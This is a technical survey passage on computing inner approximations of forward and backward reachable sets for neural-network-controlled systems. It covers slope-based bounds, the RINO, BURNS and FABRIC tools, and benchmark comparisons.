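The difficulty arises inside the control loop, not between time steps. If the system can reach every state in a set I after k steps, it can reach every successor of those states after k + 1 steps. A tool can therefore compute each underapproximation from the previous one, provided that it treats the plant and network as a single function. It must then find values that this complicated function certainly takes.

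### Bounds from slopes

Goubault and Putot use the mean-value theorem. Take a function g of one variable with a continuous derivative, on an interval with centre c and radius r (half the width). Suppose the absolute value of its slope is always between m and M. If m is positive, the slope never changes sign, so g rises throughout or falls throughout. Between the centre and either end it changes by at least m·r and at most M·r. Since g is continuous, it also takes all the values in between. Its range therefore

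- contains [g(c) − m·r, g(c) + m·r], and
- lies inside [g(c) − M·r, g(c) + M·r].

*Tractable higher-order under-approximating AE extensions for non-linear systems* (Goubault and Putot, 2021) applies this to g(x) = x² − x on [2, 3]. The value at the centre is 3.75, the radius is 0.5, and the slope 2x − 1 lies between 3 and 5. The inner bound is therefore 3.75 ± 1.5, or [2.25, 5.25], and the outer bound is 3.75 ± 2.5, or [1.25, 6.25]. The exact range is [2, 6]. Plain interval arithmetic subtracts [2, 3] from [4, 9] to get [1, 7], which is wider than the outer bound, and it gives no inner bound.

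With several variables, each contributes its own slope times its own radius, and the contributions add up. A disturbance contributes with the opposite sign, if the aim is to find the robust set defined earlier, whose states the system can reach whatever the disturbance does. Let x stand for the initial states and adjustable inputs, let w be the disturbance, and suppose the value at the centre lies between lo and hi. The bounds are

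inner: [hi − mₓ·rₓ + M_w·r_w, lo + mₓ·rₓ − M_w·r_w]

outer: [lo − Mₓ·rₓ + m_w·r_w, hi + Mₓ·rₓ − m_w·r_w]

The inner bound uses the smallest effect that the slopes allow for the initial states and adjustable inputs, and the largest possible effect for the disturbance. The outer bound uses the reverse. If the lower end of the inner bound exceeds the upper end, the inner set is empty. A safety proof instead needs an outer bound on the maximal set, so the largest effect of every variable, including the disturbance, widens the interval.

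In the running example, the slope of the next state is 1 from the plant plus the network's slope of −0.5. If a tool can establish only that the network's slope lies between −0.6 and −0.4, the loop's slope lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The initial set has centre 1.5, which leads to 0.75, and radius 0.5. Without disturbance, the inner bound is therefore 0.75 ± 0.4·0.5, or [0.55, 0.95], which lies inside the exact set [0.5, 1]. A disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1 has slope 1 and removes another 0.1 from each side, leaving [0.65, 0.85], which lies inside the exact minimal set [0.6, 0.9]. The controller's ReLUs have no derivative at zero, but the method applies because neither neuron's input changes sign for states between 1 and 2.

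Computed robust inner sets can be much smaller than the exact ones. For the product a·e, with a between 3 and 5 uncontrolled and e between 1 and 3 adjustable, the exact robust set is [5, 9]. The centre value is 8 and both radii are 1. The slope in e is a, which is at least 3, and the slope in a is e, which is at most 3. Goubault and Putot found in their 2019 paper that these two contributions cancel, so the computed set contains only the number 8. The 2021 version of the theorem gives a larger set because it allows the tool to bound the slope in a with e fixed at its centre value. That slope is exactly 2, so the set becomes 8 ± (3 − 2), or [7, 9].

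The 2019 paper computes the inner bounds with Kaucher arithmetic, which also allows intervals whose endpoints are in reverse order. For x² − x the result is [5.25, 2.25], and the reversed order shows that it is an underapproximation. A result in the normal order would be inconclusive. Kaucher arithmetic can underapproximate a formula directly only if no variable occurs in it more than once. Because x occurs twice in x² − x, the calculation uses slopes.

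### From functions to trajectories

For a control system, g is the map from the initial state and the inputs to the state at time t. A nonlinear plant usually has no formula for this map, but the method needs only two enclosures:

1. an enclosure of the one trajectory that starts at the centre of the initial set, with every input at its centre value;
2. an enclosure of the slopes of the state at time t with respect to each initial value and each input, valid for the whole initial set and all inputs.

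The slopes with respect to the initial values form a matrix J that satisfies a differential equation of its own,

dJ/dt = (∂f/∂x)·J,

where f is the right-hand side of the plant's equation and J starts as the identity matrix. The equation for the slopes with respect to the inputs has the extra term ∂f/∂u. A flowpipe tool can therefore enclose the slopes in the same way as the states.

Both enclosures are overapproximations. If the enclosure of the slopes is loose, m is too small and M too large, which shrinks the inner set but keeps it sound. As Goubault and Putot point out, a tool can therefore compute an underapproximation almost entirely with existing methods, rounding numbers outward as usual and inward only in the last step. The inner set at each time is not computed from the previous one, so it can be empty at one time and non-empty later. The enclosures still become looser over time,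 so the inner sets become less accurate.

The same enclosures can give the maximal, robust and minimal sets, because only the last step distinguishes disturbances from adjustable inputs. Goubault and Putot computed these enclosures in about a second for the car with two uncertain gains. Computing the slopes can take a long time for larger systems. For the quadrotor with 14 state variables, the overapproximation took 6.3 seconds, and the inner and outer approximations together took 996 seconds.

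If someone can choose an input that varies over time, a tool may consider only simple signals, such as those that stay constant during each time step, because leaving out options can only shrink the inner set. Leaving out disturbances can enlarge the set, because states then have to remain reachable under fewer disturbances. When Goubault and Putot let the car's gains vary, their inner set was robust only to gain signals that are linear within each time step, with limits on their size and slope.

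Goubault and Putot describe two ways to apply the method in discrete time. The first applies it to one step at a time and uses each inner set as the starting set for the next step. This is fast. On a test model with two state variables, 25 steps took 0.02 seconds, and the inner and outer sets stayed very close together. But every inner set must be non-empty in all variables jointly, and the computation ends at the first one that is not. The second treats all k steps as one function of the initial state. This requires differentiating the repeated function, which takes more computation, but an empty set at one step does not prevent a non-empty one later.

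### Why an inner set can come out empty

If the slope range of an initial value or adjustable input contains zero, its smallest magnitude is zero and the variable adds nothing to the inner set. For x² on [−1, 1], the slope lies between −2 and 2, so the inner set is the single number 0, although the exact range is [0, 1]. If no variable adds anything, the inner set is at most one point, and it is empty if rounding makes the value at the centre uncertain. A disturbance whose slope range contains zero still shrinks the inner set, because its largest slope magnitude is used.

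The 2021 paper offers two remedies. One is to divide the initial set into rings around its centre and bound the slope separately in each. For x² − x on [2, 3], the slope is at least 3.5 between 2.25 and 2.75 and at least 3 in the rest of the interval. The function therefore changes by at least 0.25·3.5 + 0.25·3 = 1.625 on either side of the centre, and the inner set grows from [2.25, 5.25] to [2.125, 5.375]. Finer rings bring the inner set closer to [2, 5.5], but it cannot grow beyond that because it is symmetric about 3.75 and the exact range extends only 1.75 below 3.75.

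The other remedy uses curvature. Goubault and Putot split x³ + x² + x + 1 on [−0.25, 0.25] into the linear part 1 + x, whose range is exactly [0.75, 1.25], and a remainder, which they enclose in [0, 0.109375]. Since the remainder could add as much as 0.109375 to the linear part's minimum, they raise the lower end by that amount and obtain [0.859375, 1.25]. The mean-value method gives only [0.875, 1.125], and the exact range is about [0.797, 1.328].

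A tool may also ignore the part of the initial set where the slopes are close to zero, since the states reached from the rest are still reachable. Splitting the initial set into pieces is less convenient than for overapproximations because there may be gaps between the resulting inner sets. The union of these sets is sound, but the tool must not fill the gaps by drawing a box around it.

With several state variables, each variable can have a large inner range even when the joint inner set is empty. In their lecture slides *Abstraction-based verification of neural networks*, Goubault and Putot use a network layer that computes x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂, with x₁ between −2 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 1. Each output takes every value between −3 and 3, but both cannot be 3 at once, because x₁ would then have to be 3. The box formed by these two exact ranges is therefore not an underapproximation of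 the possible output pairs.

To find a box of pairs that are certainly reachable, Goubault and Putot assign each input variable to one of the outputs. Each output must be able to reach every value in its range using its own input variables, whatever values the others take. For every pair of target values, this gives a rule for choosing x₁ when x₂ is known and another for choosing x₂ when x₁ is known. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some pair of inputs satisfies both rules, and this pair produces both target values. In the formulas for each output's bounds, the input variables assigned to other outputs count as disturbances.

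This condition is so strict that it gives an empty box in the example, even though the layer reaches every pair in the square from −1 to 1. If x₁ is assigned to the first output, x₂ can move the second by only 1, while x₁ can disturb it by 2. If the roles are swapped, the first output fails instead. To solve this, the tool multiplies the function by the inverse of its slope matrix at the centre, finds a box in the new coordinates and transforms it back into a skewed box. For this linear layer, the skewed box is the exact set of reachable pairs.

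Nonlinear functions behave similarly. When x₁ and x₂ are both between 0.9 and 1.1, the functions 2x₁² − x₁x₂ − 1 and x₁² + x₂² − 2 each have an inner range of [−0.38, 0.38] and an outer range of [−0.42, 0.42]. Goubault and Putot found only empty joint boxes for this pair before the change of coordinates, and a parallelogram after it.

The joint set is often unnecessary. If the unsafe states are those with x₁ above 1, the inner range of x₁ is enough to prove a violation. If the unsafe states are instead those with x₁ + x₂ above 3, the tool can apply the method to the sum as a single function.

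### RINO's results

In 2022, Goubault and Putot extended their tool RINO to neural feedback systems and described it as the first to compute inner approximations of these systems' reachable sets. This appears to be right for forward sets, though Everett and colleagues had underapproximated backward sets a year earlier. RINO represents states, control inputs and slopes by zonotopes. It treats the network as a function inside the plant's equation, so the state and the control input remain linked. To differentiate the network, RINO multiplies the weight matrices and the slopes of the activations layer by layer. An activation's slope is 1 − tanh(y)² for tanh and s·(1 − s) for a sigmoid with output s.

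The benchmarks have between two and six state variables, and most come from earlier evaluations of Verisig 2.0. One of them, B1, has the plant

dx₁/dt = x₂

dx₂/dt = u·x₂² − x₁

and starts with x₁ between 0.8 and 0.9 and x₂ between 0.5 and 0.6. Its network has three hidden layers of 20 neurons and acts every 0.2 time units until time 7. The table shows the widths of the computed ranges at the end of the horizon for B1, for the adaptive cruise control benchmark described at the start of the report, and for TORA with a tanh controller. The last two end at time 5.

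| Benchmark | Variable | Outer width | Inner width |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1, sigmoid controller | x₁ | 0.052 | 0.013 |
| | x₂ | 0.029 | empty |
| B1, tanh controller | x₁ | 0.122 | empty |
| | x₂ | 0.051 | empty |
| Cruise control | position of leading car | 1.249 | 1.249 |
| | position of following car | 1.141 | 0.843 |
| | velocity of following car | 0.113 | empty |
| | acceleration of following car | 0.322 | empty |
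| TORA | position of cart | 0.026 | 0.013 |
| | velocity of cart | 0.028 | 0.019 |
| | angle of weight | 0.029 | empty |
| | angular velocity of weight | 0.026 | empty |

The inner and outer ranges for the leading car agree to every digit in the paper, but the network does not control that car. In the parts it does control, the variables with empty inner ranges are those on which the control input acts most directly, probably because uncertainty about the network's slope affects them first. In every continuous-time benchmark, at least one variable had an empty inner range. For B2, B5 and a model of a car on a hill (Mountain Car), RINO found no inner range for any variable, although it found inner ranges for both variables in a discrete-time version of Mountain Car.

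When Goubault and Putot reduced the time step from 0.05 to 0.01, the outer range of x₁ in B1 with the sigmoid controller nearly doubled and its inner range became empty. Each step adds another zonotope approximation, and the error from the extra approximations outweighed the gain in integration accuracy.

In B1, the paper also refutes a safety property, which requires x₁ never to exceed 1. The overapproximation crosses this limit, so the property may be violated. The inner range of x₁ crosses it too, which proves that the property is violated. The joint inner sets for x₁ and x₂ are accurate only in the early steps. Later, the reachable states lie almost on a curve in the plane, and a set that thin has hardly any room for a box, even a skewed one. A controller that pulls states together can therefore make joint inner sets harder to compute.

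RINO was fast for its time. According to the paper's table for steps of 0.05, Verisig 2.0 took between 39 and 501 times as long as RINO, and ReachNN*, the successor of ReachNN, took between 9 and 215 times as long. The accompanying text gives factors from 13 to 638.5, which do not match this table. The largest difference was on the cruise control benchmark, where Verisig 2.0 needed 3,829 seconds and RINO under 8. ReachNN* timed out there and ran out of memory on TORA. RINO's times include computing inner sets, which the other two tools do not compute. Its outer ranges were about as precise as those of Verisig 2.0 and nearly always narrower than those of ReachNN*. The comparison includes none of the four tools in the 2026 competition. Goubault and Putot left out JuliaReach partly because its run times were hard to compare.

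RINO accepts only differentiable activations such as tanh and sigmoid, which excludes ReLU. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, so a tool could only assume that an unstable neuron's slope lies between the two. Even a few such neurons can make the slope range of the whole loop contain zero. Goubault and Putot were considering ways to include ReLU but expected them to be less precise.

Their later work mainly addresses more general questions. After the 2023 paper on arbitrary sequences of "for every" and "there is", *Solving quantified constraint satisfaction problems with applications to control* used the slope bounds as a test within a search. The algorithm takes a box of candidate states and tries to prove that all of them satisfy the condition or that none does. If neither proof succeeds, it halves the box and tries again, down to a minimum size. It can therefore find solution sets made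 of separate pieces, whereas a single application of the slope bounds would cover at most part of one piece.

The paper tests this on a vehicle without a neural network that moves at speed 1 for at most 0.5 time units, with a disturbance of up to 0.01 in its horizontal speed. The goal is the stretch from 0.49 to 1. The test proves that the vehicle can reach the goal from every starting position between 0.05 and 0.1, whatever the disturbance. The paper also rules out all starting positions between −0.1 and 0, but this cannot be right near 0. A vehicle that starts at 0 and drives straight ahead covers at least 0.495 even under the worst disturbance, so it reaches the goal.

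### When one simulated run is enough

A single run can refute an avoid property if a tool confirms the run with reachability analysis, as CORA does in the annual competition. This method requires no slopes and works for ReLU controllers. In the B1 example, Goubault and Putot plotted sampled trajectories that fill nearly the whole overapproximation of x₁. Verifying one of those trajectories would very probably have refuted the property too.

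The run also gives an engineer the initial state and disturbance that cause the failure, while an inner set proves that such a state exists without identifying it. But someone first has to find a failing run, and random sampling can miss a small group of bad initial states. Computing an inner set from slope bounds requires no search, although it too can miss a violation if the set is small or empty.

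For a single variable, two runs can give a larger underapproximation than the slope bounds. If the initial set is connected and the state at a fixed time depends continuously on the initial state, the variable takes every value between those reached in the two runs. For example, x² − x equals 2 at x = 2 and 6 at x = 3, so it takes every value in [2, 6] on the interval [2, 3]. This is the exact range, while the slope bounds give only [2.25, 5.25]. The same reasoning applies to neural feedback systems with continuous activations, including ReLU, because the network's output changes continuously with its input.

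This argument fails with two or more variables, because simulated points may surround a region that no trajectory enters. A joint inner set is therefore needed to prove that the system covers the region, as the sweep-avoid property requires.

Showing robustness to disturbances also requires computing a set. In the cannon example, simulation can find suitable shots for particular bullet masses, but the permitted range contains infinitely many masses. The slope bounds cover all of them because they account for the largest effect the mass can have.

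An inner set bounds the error of the overapproximation. In the cruise control benchmark, the exact range of the following car's position is at least 0.843 wide and the overapproximation is 1.141 wide, so a more precise analysis could remove at most 0.298, or about a quarter. A tool can use this bound to judge whether further refinement could remove an alarm. A large gap is harder to interpret, because either set may be the imprecise one. For B1 with the sigmoid controller, the inner range of x₁ ends up a quarter as wide as the outer one, but the samples suggest that the outer range is close to exact.

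### Forward methods for plants without networks

Inner approximations have a longer history for plants without networks, though Goubault and Putot note that far fewer methods exist for them than for overapproximations. For linear systems, several groups compute ellipsoids or polytopes inside the reachable set, since a linear map turns an ellipsoid into another ellipsoid and a polytope into another polytope without error. Other methods divide the space into small boxes and check each one, which works for nonlinear functions but needs much more computation as the number of variables grows. For polynomial systems, some groups formulate the search for an inner set as a convex optimisation problem.

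Kochdumper and Althoff's method for nonlinear differential equations encloses the boundary of the reachable set, computes an overapproximation of the whole set, and shrinks this overapproximation until it fits inside the region that the boundary surrounds. The sets are polynomial zonotopes, so they can be curved and non-convex. Without disturbances, two trajectories of a smooth differential equation never merge, so the boundary of the initial set leads to the boundary of the reachable set. A network that acts at fixed times can break this rule. Two different states may receive different control inputs and arrive at the same state one control step later, so a state from the interior of the initial set can end up on the boundary of the reachable set. The method would need an additional argument to cover a system with such a network.

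Another approach follows the differential equation backward in time. A state is reachable at time t exactly when its trajectory, followed backward for t time units, ends in the initial set. Chen and colleagues enclose the backward trajectories with Taylor models and look for a set of states whose entire enclosure lies inside the initial set. An overapproximation of the backward motion thus gives an underapproximation of the forward set. Their method also uses interval constraint solving to check a topological condition on the resulting set, and according to Goubault and Putot this scales poorly with the number of state variables. The backward step is harder with a sampled network controller, because the control input depends on the earlier state being computed.

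## Working backward from a goal

The goal's must-set is the set of states from which the system reaches the goal under every disturbance. If an underapproximation of this set contains the initial set, the reach property holds. An engineer can also use the underapproximation to find other starting states that are certain to succeed. Computing one directly would require inverting the network, but networks generally have no inverse. The methods in this section instead guess a set of starting states and check the guess with forward analysis.

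### Guess and check

Let S be a proposed set of starting states. A tool overapproximates the set of states the system can move to from S under any possible disturbance. If this overapproximation lies inside the goal, every state in S leads to the goal whatever the disturbance, so S is an underapproximation of the must-set. This holds whether S came from simulation, an optimiser or an engineer's hunch, and a bad guess wastes only computing time.

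In the running example with a disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1 and the goal [0.5, 0.9], the exact must-set for one step is [1.2, 1.6]. Its centre is 1.4, so suppose a tool tries intervals of the form 1.4 ± r. If it treats state and control input as independent intervals, the state contributes r to the spread of the next state, the control input another 0.5r and the disturbance 0.1. The image is then

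0.7 ± (1.5r + 0.1).

The goal is 0.7 ± 0.2, so the check succeeds for r up to 0.0667. The largest certified interval is [1.333, 1.467], a third as wide as the exact must-set. The previous section bounded the slope of the loop between 0.4 and 0.6. With those bounds, the image is 0.7 ± (0.6r + 0.1), so the check succeeds for r up to 0.1667 and certifies [1.233, 1.567], which is five sixths as wide as the exact must-set.

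A looser forward bound gives a smaller certified set, but the set is still correct, and any improvement in forward overapproximation also improves the must-sets. The check needs no derivatives, so it works for ReLU networks, which RINO does not support. Disturbances need no special treatment because a sound forward overapproximation already covers all of them.

To extend the check to several steps, the tool can either compute the image of S after all the steps and compare it with the goal, or use each certified set as the goal for the next. If every state in S₁ leads to the goal in one step and every state in S₂ leads to S₁ in one step, then every state in S₂ leads to the goal in two. The second method keeps each problem small, but if one set leaves out a state that does reach the goal, the next set also leaves out the states that lead to it.

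When a check fails, either some state in S can miss the goal or the forward bound is too loose, and the check alone does not show which. Finding a large S that passes is the hard part.

### From the network's preimage to the loop

A related problem for a network in isolation is to find which inputs produce an output in a given set. These inputs form the *preimage* of the set. Akinwande and colleagues cite two works on approximating preimages: a 2024 work by Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska on provable underapproximations, and PREMAP, a more general framework from 2025.

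Linear relaxation can underapproximate a preimage without inverting the network. Suppose the condition on the output is N(x) ≥ 0, and the relaxation gives a·x + b ≤ N(x) for every x in some box. Every x in the box with a·x + b ≥ 0 then satisfies the condition, and these inputs form a polytope inside the preimage. Dividing the box and relaxing the network again on each part gives tighter bounds, and the union of the resulting polytopes usually fills more of the preimage.

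For a controller, the preimage of a set of control inputs is the set of states in which the network chooses one of those inputs. A reach proof requires the states that lead to the goal, and which control inputs are suitable depends on the state. For example, a braking force that stops a slow car before a line lets a fast car roll past it. Because there is no fixed set of good outputs, a tool can't simply compute the preimage of one. It has to consider the state and the output together, along with the plant and the disturbance, and repeat this when the proof covers several steps.

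With a linear plant, this takes little extra work. Let the next state be x′ = A·x + B·N(x) + w, and suppose one side of the goal requires g·x′ ≤ h. The relaxation gives an upper bound g·B·N(x) ≤ a·x + b over a box, and the largest value of g·w over all permitted disturbances is some number m. Any x in the box with

g·A·x + a·x + b + m ≤ h

then satisfies this side of the goal under every disturbance. One such inequality for each side of the goal gives a polytope inside the must-set. The early underapproximations of backward sets by Everett and colleagues are also for linear plants.

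If the plant is nonlinear, its dynamics must also be bounded. In *Goal-Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems via Backward Reachability*, Zhang, Winn and colleagues (2025) replace the plant with its linearisation at one point and shrink the target by a bound on the linearisation error. For example, if there is no controller, the next state is x² and the target is [0.9, 1.1], the linearisation at x = 1 is 2x − 1. It differs from x² by (x − 1)², which is at most 0.01 for x between 0.9 and 1.1. Shrinking the target by 0.01 at each end gives [0.91, 1.09], which the linearised system reaches in one step from every x in [0.955, 1.045]. This interval lies inside the exact backward set, which runs from about 0.949 to 1.049.

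Zhang and colleagues represent the graph of a ReLU network exactly, so the network adds no error. The representation is a union of constrained zonotopes, which are zonotopes whose weights must also satisfy linear equations. Each piece corresponds to one possible combination of active and inactive neurons. To choose the region for the error bound, the method first overapproximates the backward set and takes a box around it, so a tighter overapproximation also gives a larger underapproximation. The number of pieces can grow rapidly with the number of steps. When it does, the method keeps only a well-spread selection, which is sound because leaving out pieces can only shrink an underapproximation.

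Zhang and colleagues study systems that have no disturbance but do have a second control input, which a planner can choose freely. Their sets contain the states from which some choice of this input leads to the target, so they are not must-sets for a fixed controller. If the second input is always zero, though, their theorem gives states from which the network alone reaches the target.

### How BURNS finds the nearest failure

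*BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2026; first appeared in 2025) adapts an idea from the verification of image classifiers. A robustness verifier takes a picture that the network labels "cat" and computes how far the pixels can change before the label might change. The network labels every picture within that distance "cat", so these pictures underapproximate the set of all pictures it labels "cat". BURNS replaces the picture with a state from which the system reaches the goal.

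For each number of steps t, the algorithm does the following:

1. It draws sample states from a given domain, simulates t steps from each, and keeps those that end in the goal.
2. It writes t steps of the control loop as a mixed-integer linear program. The encoding of the ReLU network is exact, and OVERT's piecewise-linear functions bound the plant from both sides.
3. For each kept sample, it asks the solver for the nearest state from which these constraints allow the system to end outside the goal.
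4. It uses the distance to that state as the half-width of a box around the sample.

The union of the boxes is the underapproximation for t steps. Distance is the largest difference in any one state variable, so each box has the same width in every variable. A final state outside the goal violates at least one of the inequalities that define the goal, and the program encodes which one with variables that must be 0 or 1.

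The box is sound because every state in its interior is closer to the sample than the nearest state that could miss the goal. OVERT's bounds allow every real trajectory and also some that the plant cannot follow. These extra trajectories can only bring the nearest failing state closer, which shrinks the box. This reasoning works because the program searches for trajectories that miss the goal. If it searched for states with some permitted trajectory into the goal, the extra trajectories would enlarge the set and make it unsound.

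If the solver stops early, the failing state it has found may not be the nearest one, so a box that extends to it may be too large. But mixed-integer solvers also maintain a proven lower bound on the smallest distance to a failing state, and a box with that half-width is sound whenever the solver stops. The plant bounds hold only over a chosen domain, so this domain must contain the trajectories that start in the boxes.

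The test system is a robot that moves in the plane at constant speed. A network with three layers of ten ReLU neurons chooses the robot's heading once per second. The goal is a rectangle two units wide and one unit high. The table shows how much of the true backward set the boxes cover, estimated from 10,000 random states per time step.

| Samples per step | Total time | Covered, 1 step back | Covered, 7 steps back | Covered, all steps together |
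|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1 min | 34% | 34% | 59% |
| 15 | 8.5 min | 85% | 64% | 88% |
| 25 | 13.2 min | 96% | 80% | 94% |

In this two-dimensional example, a few boxes cover most of the set. Each further step takes much longer to compute because it adds another copy of the plant and network to the program. The seventh step alone took more than half of the total time.

To prove the reach property, BURNS must show that the initial set lies inside the union of all the boxes. It does this with another mixed-integer program, which searches for an initial state outside every box. If there is none, every initial state reaches the goal, though possibly at different times. With seven steps and 15 samples per step, this program has 420 binary variables but took less than 0.1 seconds to solve. An engineer can therefore test many initial sets quickly once the boxes are computed.

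The example includes two initial squares, each half a unit wide. For the first, the proof succeeded with 15 and 25 samples per step but not with 5. For the second, which is farther from the goal, it failed every time. The failure does not prove that any trajectory from the second square misses the goal, because the boxes do not fill the backward set.

### FABRIC's outer sets

BURNS draws its samples from a fixed domain, so most of them are wasted if the backward set occupies only a small part of it. FABRIC first computes an outer set, an overapproximation of the may-set, and searches for the inner set inside it. Restricting the search this way excludes no valid states, because a state from which every disturbance leads to the target is also one from which some disturbance does.

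FABRIC computes outer sets with an algorithm called DRiPy. It encodes the ReLU network and polyhedral enclosures of the plant in a mixed-integer program, requires the next state to lie in the target, and finds the smallest and largest possible value of each current state variable. It then repeats the calculation over the resulting box, as DRIP does for linear plants, until the box's volume hardly changes or the number of rounds reaches a limit. Unlike the earlier nonlinear method of Rober and colleagues, DRiPy does not need limits on the control input in advance.

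Akinwande and colleagues compared DRiPy with HyBReach-MILP, the most precise version of that method. They used discrete-time versions of three competition benchmarks and trained three networks of different sizes for each. TORA and Unicycle have four state variables, and Attitude has six. The table gives the range of computing times and volumes across the three networks for five steps backward from the unsafe set.

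| Benchmark | HyBReach-MILP | DRiPy without refinement | DRiPy with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 1.1–1.4 s, volume 0.14 | 1.6–2.6 s, volume 0.16–0.17 | 5.2–6.7 s, volume 0.04 |
| Unicycle | 4,740–5,501 s, volume 1,700–1,840 | 55–101 s, volume 151 | 125–1,898 s, volume 40–42 |
| Attitude | 1,872–2,257 s, volume 373,000 | 78–146 s, volume 25,700 | 627–1,166 s, volume 125 |

On TORA, HyBReach-MILP was faster and slightly more precise than DRiPy without refinement, because it represents the plant more accurately. On the other two benchmarks, it often reached the time limit of 900 seconds per solver call, which made its results loose. For Attitude, the HyBReach-MILP set fills 63% of the operating domain, which has a volume of about 593,000, and therefore excludes little of it. The refined DRiPy set fills about 0.02%.

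### Three ways to propose an inner set

To find an inner set, FABRIC searches the outer set for the largest box whose forward overapproximation lies in the target. Its three methods differ in how they choose candidate boxes.

SHARP shrinks the outer box towards its centre, with a separate factor for each state variable, and searches for the largest factors that pass the forward check. Each trial requires a forward computation, which can be slow. The inner box has the same centre as the outer box, so SHARP works poorly if the must-set is off-centre in the outer box.

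CRISP spreads sample states evenly over the outer set and tests each one. It keeps those from which the system reaches the target under every disturbance, then finds the largest box inside their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. This box can lie anywhere in the outer set, and it needs a forward check only at the end. But if the must-set has a hole or a dent, the hull may also include states that miss the target.

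CLEAN is meant for such irregular sets. It keeps the samples that fail and looks for the largest box that contains none of them. To exclude a failing sample, the box must end before it or begin after it in at least one dimension. Choosing a dimension and a side for every failing sample requires integer variables, whose number grows with the number of failing samples and the number of dimensions.

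The boxes from CRISP and CLEAN are only candidates, since there may be states between the samples that miss the target. FABRIC overapproximates the set of states reachable from each candidate and accepts the candidate only if that set lies in the target. If the check fails, the candidate becomes the new outer set, and the search starts again inside it. The samples therefore affect the size of the inner set but not its soundness, which depends only on the forward check.

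To keep the optimisation simple, both methods maximise the sum of the box's half-widths instead of its volume. This can favour long, thin boxes. For example, a two-dimensional box with half-widths of 1 and 0.01 has a larger sum than one with half-widths of 0.5 and 0.5, but its area is 0.04 instead of 1. Maximising the volume would avoid this but generally take longer.

### Inner sets on three benchmarks

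The next table compares these methods with BURNS, which Akinwande and colleagues describe as the only earlier tool for computing inner backward sets of nonlinear neural feedback systems. They reimplemented BURNS from its description. Each method computes five steps backward from the goal, and the volumes are in units of 0.0001.

| Benchmark | BURNS | SHARP | CRISP | CLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 33–66 s, volume 4.7–6.4 | 7–11 s, volume 0.2–0.8 | 9–14 s, volume 3.8 | 7–10 s, volume 0.02 |
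| Unicycle | 606–1,524 s, no usable set | 126–219 s, volume 59 | 117–191 s, volume 86–343 | 36–73 s, volume 147–167 |
| Attitude | no usable set | 17,834–18,528 s, volume 1.3 | 5,297–5,724 s, volume 6.7–6.9 | 13,455–14,280 s, volume 4.1–4.5 |

BURNS found the largest sets on TORA. They were 1.7 times as large as CRISP's for the two smaller networks and 1.2 times as large for the largest, but took about four times as long to compute. On Unicycle, BURNS finished without finding a set of positive volume. On Attitude, it struggled to find any sample that reaches the goal. The goal has a volume of 1, so a backward set of similar size would contain only about one in 593,000 random samples from the domain. BURNS could not find a usable set even with 50 million samples, the most that fit in memory. CRISP and CLEAN avoid this problem by sampling from the outer set.

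Of FABRIC's three methods, CRISP gave the largest set in eight of the nine cases. CLEAN gave the largest set in the other case, the one with the largest Unicycle network. SHARP always found a set, but its sets were usually much smaller, and it took about five hours on Attitude.

The comparison may understate what BURNS can do. It counts the best of ten attempts, whereas BURNS is designed to combine the boxes from many samples. For Attitude, BURNS also used looser bounds on the plant than on the other benchmarks, because it otherwise exceeded the time limit. The original implementation of BURNS might also have behaved differently from the one tested. On the other hand, FABRIC runs a final forward check on its sets, while the comparison relies on the soundness of the construction for BURNS.

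All the inner sets are small compared with the goals. CRISP's sets for Attitude have less than a thousandth of the goal's volume. In six dimensions, this corresponds to about 30% of the goal's width per variable, which is a less extreme difference. The goal's volume is also an inexact standard, because the true must-set may be larger or smaller than the goal. The results don't include an estimate like the one BURNS gives for the robot of how much of the true set the boxes cover.

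These benchmarks also barely test how the methods cope with disturbances. Attitude has none, and the only disturbance in Unicycle changes the velocity by at most 0.0001 per unit of time. The may-set and the must-set are therefore identical or nearly identical. A large disturbance would make the must-set smaller and probably harder to find.

Earlier in 2026, *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues) outlined the same approach without experimental results. It defines only one backward set, the must-set, and uses it for both goals and unsafe sets. When there is a disturbance, safety requires the may-set instead. The paper's optimisation problem does overapproximate the may-set, however, and the later FABRIC paper defines the two sets separately.

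### Joining the forward and backward parts

Must-sets are most useful near the end of the horizon, where forward sets have accumulated the most error, so FABRIC uses them for the last steps. Let Y be the forward overapproximation at the step where the forward and backward parts meet, and let S be a certified inner set for the remaining steps. If Y lies inside S, every trajectory is in S at that step, so the reach property holds.

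Y may contain states the system never reaches, and S may omit states that would lead to the goal. Both errors make it harder for Y to fit inside S, so if Y does fit, the exact sets would fit too.

Usually, though, this combination cannot prove a reach property that the forward method could not prove alone. Certifying S already requires showing that the forward overapproximation from S ends in the goal. If starting from a smaller set never enlarges the computed image, a forward computation from Y will also end in the goal. The combination's advantages are therefore shorter computing time and reuse, because S does not depend on the initial set and the same S can serve many initial sets. Working backward can add more for avoid properties, as in the earlier example of the robot that passes an obstacle on either side.

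Akinwande and colleagues compared FABRIC with the method it uses for its forward part. They used refined DRiPy and CRISP for its backward part. Times are in seconds and again cover three networks per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Forward + backward steps | Forward analysis alone | FABRIC, reach property | FABRIC, avoid property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 + 5 | 2.0–3.3 | 10.1–16.7 | 6.4–8.9 |
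| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 1,158–2,928 | 261–385 | 260–409 |
| Attitude | 8 + 2 | 5,823–7,223 | 7,350–10,659 | 3,459–4,182 |

On Unicycle, FABRIC was 4.4 to 7.6 times as fast for each property. On TORA it was slower, because forward analysis takes only a few seconds and the backward part adds more work than it saves. On Attitude it was about 1.7 times as fast for the avoid property but took 20 to 50% longer for the reach property, whose inner sets require repeated forward checks.

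A single forward run can check both properties, while FABRIC needs a separate backward computation for each. When its two times are added together, FABRIC is still 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast as the forward run on Unicycle, but it takes about twice as long on Attitude and about eight times as long on TORA. The sum probably counts FABRIC's forward part twice, so an implementation that shares it between the two properties should be faster.

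It is unclear how much of the gain on Unicycle comes from working backward. FABRIC handles the first 47 steps in four blocks of ten and one of seven, solving one optimisation problem per block. These problems can become much harder with each added step, so shortening the last block may alone save a lot of time. A forward analysis that also restarted from a box after step 47 would show whether this explains the gain, but the comparison does not include one.

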